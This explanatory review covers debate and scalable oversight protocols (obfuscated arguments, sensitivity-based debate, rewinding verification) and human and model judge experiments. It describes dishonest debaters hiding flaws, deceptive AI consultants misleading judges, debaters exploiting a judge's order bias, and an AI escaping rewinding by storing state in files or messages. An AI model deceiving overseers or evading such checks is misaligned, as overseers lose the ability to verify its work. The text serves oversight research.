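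Bob can always tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is very unlikely to contain an error and the other says probably contains one. She can check a step, but it will almost always be correct either way. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. To rule for the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

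A judge can sometimes tell whether a debater has failed to find a flaw because there is none or because it is too hard to find. For example, a computer can quickly show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice argues that it has no factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. If Bob could reliably say which half of this was false, he could factor the number. Alice also claims that there is a mistake somewhere in Bob's proof that the computer's test works. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, because Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as good evidence for Bob, without treating his failure to find the factors as evidence for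 her.

The judge therefore must decide whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Experts often make this judgement about the subject by feel. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to justify this in steps that a layperson could check. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might get suspicious of an argument because energy arguments are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. So the overseer needs some of the expertise that debate was supposed to make unnecessary, and the circularity objection is largely right here.

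The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes said in the same interview that the team had not robustly shown that people can win debates this way. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at it with practice. In reply to a reader of the update, the team said it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the recipe in logic doesn't depend on the experiments. It works whenever the debaters are unsure about enough intermediate statements, as real debaters usually are.

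Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose an error. This is possible if the argument is short enough to check almost completely, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. Later protocols formalize each of these conditions in a theorem.

### Arguments short enough to write out

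One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, in language the judge can understand. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove what such a debate can achieve with cross-examination. One debater, Bob, doesn't need unlimited computing power, because the other, Alice, has written out every step and he can go through them one at a time.

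If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$. The result covers every problem whose solution people could in principle verify by reading a full written argument of length polynomial in the length of the question. For example, an AI system could draft a very long contract, and a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

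People often disagree about a step, so the paper also treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person, who says yes with some probability. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and excludes a study because its method is clearly flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study has a clear flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

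Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so this version requires that shifting each probability by at most $\delta$ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$, for some modest $K$. Taking the average of a thousand yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but checking whether the number of yeses is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

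The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with $K^2$ and can be very large. For $K = 1$, the published protocol tests whether Alice's stated probability is off by 1/600 or more, and its formula gives about 20 million judgements on the one disputed step. Proofs often use larger constants than they need, but any poll that can detect a difference of 1/600 requires hundreds of thousands of answers. This matters mostly for training, because afterwards no people take part and Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects.

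The guarantee requires somebody to write the argument out in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that this may be impossible because the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident in many more cases than those where she could write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify to that standard.

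The theorem also does not protect against systematic human errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where human judgements are wrong on some questions as an open problem.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for problems whose full argument is too long to write out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to challenge one of his estimates. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, hiding it gives her no advantage. The guarantee holds for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, meaning roughly that small errors about the sub-claims don't change the main answer.

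*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* identifies two limits to this guarantee. First, it holds only on average, so successful training would make the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions. An overseer judging one important plan cannot tell whether it belongs to that fraction. Second, Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, but there may be no single reply that beats them all. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. According to the paper, it is probably harder to train for than a game in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

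The paper's own protocol handles the same class of problems without either limit. In its main example, an AI system called Alice has done social science research and claims that one of her statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept this claim if a majority of the published papers on the question are correct and support the assumption. Each sub-claim is about one paper. Alice says two thirds of the papers support the assumption.

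Suppose that the majority is really against her. Then she must have given false answers about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is the difference between two thirds and a half. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds that she says support her, so his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If he picks eleven times, his chance of missing every false answer is below 5%. He doesn't need to know which papers are the problem, so it doesn't matter that Alice has hidden her errors well.

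If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, being wrong about just one of those 50 makes her claim false. Bob may have to check all 50 to find the error.

The protocol measures this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, or sensitivity for short, written $\rho$. Call a set of sub-claims decisive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her main answer. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that the weights in every decisive set add up to at least 1. He makes the total weight as small as he can under that condition, and this smallest total is the sensitivity:

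$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every decisive set } B.$$

Bob then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's main answer is false, the sub-claims she answered falsely form a decisive set, because correcting all of them would reverse her main answer. Their weights sum to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the first example $\rho$ is 4. When Alice claims 50 of 99, each of the 50 is decisive by itself and needs a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50.

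A whole debate goes like this:

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers have to produce her main answer under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob works out the sensitivity. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim at random, using his weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
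4. After $d$ rounds the judge decides the last sub-claim, and Alice loses if the judge disagrees with her answer.

Alice has to lose when her argument is too sensitive, because otherwise a dishonest Alice would always make such arguments. If she claims only 50 of 99 papers, she can hide one false answer among many true ones. The limit forces her to claim a wide margin, which, if false, requires so many false answers that random picks will find one.

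The chance of finding a false answer shrinks with every round. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, Bob follows a falsehood all the way to the judge with probability at least one in $4^5$, or 1,024. To catch a false claim with 95% probability, the debaters have to repeat the debate about 3,070 times, and each repetition ends with one claim for the judge. Checking everything in a five-round argument with 99 sub-claims at each split would mean judging $99^5$ final claims, or about 9.5 billion, which is about three million times as many.

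The cost rises quickly as Alice's margin gets smaller. These are the exact figures for 99 papers, where a two-thirds majority has a sensitivity slightly below 4:

| Papers Alice says support her | False answers she needs if the majority is against her | Sensitivity | Sensitivity to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 4,800 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
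| 50 | 1 | 50 | 312,500,000 |

The restriction also hurts honest debaters. If 50 of the 99 papers support Alice, she is right but still loses unless she finds a sturdier argument. The paper calls the restriction very natural for fuzzy human judgements, since people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on such judgements at every step and fails if one is wrong. That seems right for literature reviews, but it is less convincing for claims such as "this program has no flaw", where every part has to be sound and the sensitivity is therefore as large as the number of parts. An honest Alice also has to know the right answer to every sub-claim she lists, because Bob may pick any of them. An expert who is sure of her conclusion but not of all the steps a layperson would need cannot do this.

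The limit on sensitivity does not by itself rule out obfuscated arguments. In the logic recipe, each claim rests on two others that both have to be true, which gives a sensitivity of only 2. But after 20 rounds, the work required is $2^{20}$, or about a million, which is no better than checking every claim. To keep the work down, an overseer also has to limit the number of rounds.

The judge's mistakes also matter more than in a single debate. Suppose she wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims. Over 3,070 repetitions, she would rule against an honest Alice about 31 times, whereas a dishonest Alice's false answer might reach her only three times. Asking several colleagues about each claim she rejects would remove most of these errors, but only if the errors are random.

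### Judges who cannot explain their verdicts

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound showing that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using the judge's verdicts but no information about how the judge reaches them.

The proof compares two possible judges. Suppose a checker can ask for $m$ verdicts on the claims at the bottom of an argument with sensitivity $\rho$ at every split and $d$ rounds. There is always a second possible judge whose verdicts would lead to the opposite overall answer, but who disagrees with the first only on a set of claims that the checker is unlikely to ask about. Unless one of the questions falls in that set, both judges give the same replies. The checker's chance of giving a particular answer can therefore differ between them by at most $m/\rho^d$. To be right with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ whichever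 judge it faces, it needs

$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For a 5% error rate, a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, that is 922 verdicts. The protocol needs about 3,070 for the same error rate, so a better protocol could need about a third as many.

This bound applies to every problem, not just the worst ones, provided that the claims at the bottom are all different. It holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole argument. Bob could save the judge time by predicting her verdicts and showing her only a claim that fails, but his predictions count toward the bound too, so the total work stays the same.

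Many experts are judges of this kind. An experienced reviewer may recognise a badly designed study without being able to explain how she knew. If she can only give verdicts, no debate rules, however clever, will let her check fragile arguments with little effort. She can ask for arguments that are less fragile or have fewer layers, but if none exist, she has to go without an answer.

An overseer who can explain how she judges may be better off. In cross-examination, the judge reads only a few bits because everyone knows the rule for each gate. Classical results about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, are likewise strong because they assume access to the computation's code. The paper considers it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement this way, but leaves open whether a weaker assumption would help. A reviewer's checklist might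 be a modest example, because it turns part of a verdict into rules that a program can apply. Developers could also train a model to imitate the overseer and use the model's code, but any guarantee would then cover the model's verdicts instead of hers.

### Checking a single AI system by rewinding it

Debate needs a debater who argues for the right answer. If both AI systems are dishonest, neither has a reason to expose the false step. The sensitivity-based protocol depends less on such a debater than the other protocols do, because Bob only has to do a calculation and draw a random number, which an ordinary program could do in simple cases such as a majority vote. Two papers from 2026 describe protocols without a second AI system.

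Chen, Kalai and Xi did this first, for robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgements change. Their protocols require substantially more work from the verifier than debate does. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce that work by using the overseer's control of the machine running the AI system. She can save the system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The system then has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

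In their protocol, the AI system first works out a long record of the computation, including every human judgement it claims to have relied on. The system encodes the record so that the verifier can check its consistency by reading a few places, but doesn't send it to her. She rewinds the system to the moment it finished the record and asks for one small piece, then rewinds it again and asks for another. She also compares a random sample of the claimed judgements with real ones. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the claimed judgements must be wrong too, so a sample of around $1/\varepsilon$ has a good chance of including a wrong one. A dishonest system gets a wrong output accepted with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the check lowers this further.

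This is the same idea as Bob's random picks, but the sampling is less targeted. When Alice claims a two-thirds majority, a sixth of all the papers must be switched to the other side to reverse the result. If her answer is false, a random pick from all the papers reveals this with probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 if Bob picks only from the papers she says support her.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations with between 256 and about 67 million calls to a judge, which was a six-pixel digit classifier like the one in the first debate experiment. They set the chance of accepting a wrong output at one in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times. Random sampling can be that reliable with 76 samples only if roughly 30% of the judgements would have to be false to make the output wrong, so these computations were very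 robust. Rewinding was faster than running the computation only from about seven million calls upwards, and at the largest size the verifier needed an eighth of the time.

The protocol requires a complete description of the computation in advance, which the verifier has to process once before she can check anything quickly. That could suit a fixed procedure that the overseer applies to many sets of documents, but not an argument that Alice makes up as she goes along, which the sensitivity-based protocol allows. The guarantee also fails if the AI system can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a file or send a message could record the earlier questions, so the overseer has to be sure she has reset everything it can reach.

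## People judging debates on texts and topics they do not know

All the debate protocols described so far rely on the judge to get the final claim right. Since 2022, several teams have measured how often people do. Most of their experiments use the QuALITY questions mentioned earlier, which are about stories that the debaters have read and the judge has not.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was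 wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story, but it had about 5,000 words, far too many to read in that time.

On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% when they also had the excerpts, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions. So the debaters helped judges by picking out evidence, and their arguments added no further benefit.

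In that experiment the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them five minutes for each judgement, and let them abstain if unsure. The judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

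Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported the first success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges could not open the story, but debaters could quote from it, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could tell them from invented ones. Judges could ask questions, and after each round they gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

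The experimenters compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for one answer. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. Consultancy is meant as a worst case of training on human approval, where one system tries to convince one person and nobody contradicts it.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would come up about 4% of the time. Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (an average of 5.8%, against 3.5%), so the amount of evidence doesn't explain debate's advantage. In consultancy, the judge had no one to produce the passages that the consultant left out. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancy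 verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

This result is compatible with the two earlier ones because it comes from a different comparison. Parrish and her colleagues compared judges who read excerpts with arguments for both sides to judges who read only the excerpts. Michael and his colleagues compared debates between two advocates to consultancy, in which a single advocate lied half the time. Hearing both sides could be much safer than hearing one and still be no better than reading well-chosen excerpts. The 2023 debates were also longer and let the judge ask questions, which may have made the arguments more useful, but no judge saw the quotations alone, so the experiment did not test this. The team also added consultancy partway through, and the mix of participants changed over the months, so the debate and consultancy groups are not perfectly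 matched.

With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and others, used stronger models and better prompts on the same kind of hidden text. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the result matched his own. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and they were at least not overconfident. A language model judge became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants got better at persuading. Michael points out that the model judge believed the consultant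 about 90% of the time, which weakens the second finding. In a later study, his group trained a better-calibrated judge and again found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

All of these experiments closed a gap in the judges' access to information rather than in their skill. In one question from Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship is carrying human captives, and the judge has to say whether it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. One debater quotes the ship talking about its masters. The other suggests that these masters are probably bounty hunters, and the first replies that the story never mentions any. A judge can follow this exchange without special knowledge. She can't confirm that bounty hunters never appear, but if they did, the second debater would have every reason to quote the passage.

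### Science questions with nothing to quote

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people, recruited online, on ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. There was no hidden text, and the debaters could assert whatever they liked. The experimenters told participants not to look anything up.

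Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has or has not built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

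In the debate on that question, one debater says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes. The other replies that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can easily tell who is right, but one who has never heard of it sees two confident paragraphs that contradict each other. She has no genuine quotation to settle the matter, which leaves her in the same position as Goldman's novice between two experts.

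The table gives the results for people who judged alone, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and gave up only 11% of their right ones. If confused judges had just started guessing, their accuracy would also have moved from 41% towards 50%, but they would have given up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

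But 57.6% is only 7.6 points above chance on a question with two possible answers, and with 92 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The experiment therefore shows that debate improved the judges' answers, but not that their final answers were better than chance. The judges started below 50% partly because the experimenters balanced the sample between true and false general beliefs and wrote the false statements to be plausible.

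Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but the counts in the table allow one. The difference in final accuracy, 8.9 points, is not significant (p is about 0.25). The difference in improvement is larger (p is about 0.03 on a simple test), but that p-value is not corrected for the many other comparisons in the study. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, partly because more of its members held the true general belief, so it had less room to improve. Debate probably helped these people more than consultancy, but the evidence is weaker than the two separate results suggest.

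Consultancy changed many people's minds, about equally in both directions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found something similar in conversations between people and a single AI system. When people were unsure of their first answer, models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but this protection is limited because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

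### Confidence and voting

An overseer who is often wrong can still be useful if she knows when she is likely to be wrong. People's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative. In a pool of Carro's participants, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. About a quarter of the verdicts had a confidence of at least 85, and 75.0% of these were right. One could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the others elsewhere, although judges who reported at least 85 were still overconfident. Judges in the 2023 story debates were also overconfident, but less so. They were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

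Judges' confidence alone is a poor indicator of whether a method works. It rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly, and only from 58 to 68 in debate.

In a reanalysis, Carro and colleagues also simulated juries by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counting the verdicts each person had given alone. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both increases). Panels that were guessing would be unlikely to get 47 of 72 right, as the weighted panels did, but weighting gained only two panels over a simple majority.

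Most of the benefit of voting is what we would expect from averaging out random errors. In the experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time. Voting is much less effective against errors that people share. When most members of a panel started with the false general belief, weighted votes raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4%, so these panels were still wrong more often than right.

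In another condition, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### When the judge already has a view

A judge's first opinion made a large difference. Of the 45 people who began with the false general belief and then read a debate, 20% were right before reading it and 44% after. Among the 47 who began with the true belief, the share who were right rose from 62% to 70%. The debate seemed to help the first group more, though the groups were small, but that group still ended 26 points behind.

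These opinions were not strong, as the topics were unfamiliar and the average judge started with a confidence of 58. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and others, covers COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree much more firmly. Its human judges had differing beliefs about COVID-19 and assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Debate outperformed consultancy there too, but according to Carro and colleagues, those judges gained less than their own did. Stronger opinions may be the reason, or Rahman's judges may have started with higher accuracy and had less left to gain. Neither study can separate these explanations, because the two studies differ in subject, debaters and participants.

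The story experiments avoid the problem of judges who already have an opinion about the answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, because the questions were about obscure science fiction. But an overseer of real AI systems will usually have some opinion about the answer before she hears any arguments.

### The same debates before model judges

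Language models judging Carro's debates benefited much less than people did. Most of the models already knew the facts, so they had little to learn and could be talked out of right answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of significance (p = .068), and it did no better with consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

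Much of Gemma's decline came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first, and 27.3% when it came second. A debater trained to win could exploit this kind of systematic error.

To imitate the human experiment, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and slightly less accurate when it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its overall accuracy rising from 50.3% to 60.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompts told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that stuck to a falsehood may just have been following the first instruction.

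Claude judges' confidence was also less useful than people's. In the jury experiments, Claude judges who were assigned a false belief were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so an overseer who kept only their confident verdicts would have favored wrong answers.

Increasing the size of model juries from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Forcing three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But deliberation helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, as one would expect if their members shared fewer errors.

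In Khan's experiment, by contrast, model judges did benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. A model that has not seen a story has to learn about it from the debaters, whereas one that read about Concorde in training gains nothing from hearing about it again. This can't be the whole explanation, because human judges did correct false beliefs, but it fits the weak results others have found with model judges on code and logic.

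### What people had to supply themselves

In the story debates, the judge had to understand short quotations, notice when a debater avoided a point, and wait for a reply before deciding. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of each wrong verdict, often finding more than one. In 38% of these cases the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Judges could avoid most of these mistakes by being more careful, without having read the story. In 46% of the cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

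So the judges in these debates only had to read carefully, which they could already do, and the debate supplied what they lacked. The same-ability premise is therefore false here. The judges scored 84%, not far below the practical ceiling, which the team puts at 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. These judges did have unusual advantages, though. Most were experienced debaters, they judged many debates, and they learnt the right answer after each one. Carro's participants judged one debate each, without practice, and could not ask the debaters anything.

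In the science debates, the judge had to decide which of two unsupported assertions about the world to believe, which required much of the knowledge she lacked. Somebody who already knows that Concorde flew passengers can judge the debate easily but hardly needs it. The need for prior knowledge would explain why the final verdicts depended so much on what people believed at the start.

The overlap was not complete. Of the 36 people who held the false general belief and first picked the wrong specific statement, 13 changed to the right one. Something in the arguments must have helped them. Carro and colleagues did not ask what, but the dishonest debater's position may have been part of it. The rules made him argue from the general falsehood, so in the example he had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. A liar who could choose his own argument would probably admit that Concorde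 flew and dispute only the ban, which would give a judge much less to notice.

Even the science questions were not hard to understand. Anyone reliably told that Concorde flew from 1976 can use that fact without further skill. Participants lacked the fact and a reason to trust whoever stated it. One remedy would be to let the debaters quote from reference works and have software confirm the quotations, as in the story experiments. The judge's task would then be closer to the one people did well, although she would also have to decide which reference works to trust. This remedy would not help with subjects where she could read every relevant source and still be unable to tell which debater is right. The physics debates at OpenAI were closer to that situation.

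## Weaker models judging debates about code and logic puzzles

Debates about code and logic puzzles test a skill gap more directly than the science debates did. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and researchers can check the answer with a program. The judge is usually a weaker language model, which costs less than hiring people and makes it possible to run thousands of debates. The results may not apply to human judges, since people and models reacted differently to the same debates in Carro's experiment.

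### Lacking the text and lacking the skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared gaps in access and in skill between judges and debaters within one experiment. They turned nine sets of questions into choices between two answers. In three sets, the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't open. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

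Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of question, but consultancy was easy to beat because half the consultants had to argue for the wrong answer. A judge who answers without any help is harder to beat. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone, though all of them did best when they could read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little (p = .037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself.

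They also read 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly on a set of simple logic puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether a conclusion, such as that a cat named Fae is not herbivorous, follows from a list of premises. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The debate had reduced the question to one faulty inference, as intended, and the judge still got that inference wrong. This judge was as capable as the debaters, so a gap in ability can't explain its mistakes.

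The same study also tested advisers that picked their own answer, as an AI system normally would. Judges in consultancy were equally convinced whether the adviser had picked the right answer or the wrong one. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges were a bit worse at accepting right choices and much better at noticing wrong ones. That trade-off is good if the verdicts will be used as training rewards, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

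### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a program has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to get every cell right in the output grid for a new input.

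In their version of debate, a strong model (the proposer) answers the question. A copy of it (the critic) reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. The proposer and critic then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In consultancy, only the proposer speaks. No model has to defend an answer it judges false, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in the earlier experiments. The debate is also less adversarial than the one Irving and colleagues proposed. Under the instructions for the programming problems, the proposer and critic both win when the program is right and the critic agrees with it.

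The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1 because most of the answers were right, which makes plain accuracy flattering to a judge who approves everything. For one kind of verdict, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For the verdict "correct", TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers she accepts, and FN is the number of right answers she rejects. The verdict "incorrect" has its own F1, where TP is the number of wrong answers she rejects, and FP and FN swap places. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are right and a judge approves all 100. Her accuracy is 74%, but her F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is 0.43.

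| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Debate minus consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
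| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, with no measurable benefit in the other two. The gains look smaller in plain accuracy. For the larger Qwen pair, a 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 80% to 88%.

Debate, which adds a critic, improved on consultancy mostly because judges rejected more wrong answers. The published error rates imply that Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. The share fell from about half to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5.

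On the code problems, a second adviser was not an effective substitute for a critic. Elasky and colleagues had two independent consultants each defend their own answer, which took more computing but added no criticism. This setup made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### What the critic has to add

All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and, as critics, correctly judged 76% to 91% of the answers. This fits Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, but the principle alone doesn't seem to explain why a critic helps, because it also held in the two pairings where debate didn't help.

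The comparison is a poor guide because it is so easy to pass. A critic who approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so a critic who spots any errors, without making up too many, will do better. The judge needs to know whether the critic is more accurate than she is. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. The next table shows the share of correct verdicts, calculated from their published error rates.

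| Debater and judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 81% | 92% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 70% | 81% | 78% |
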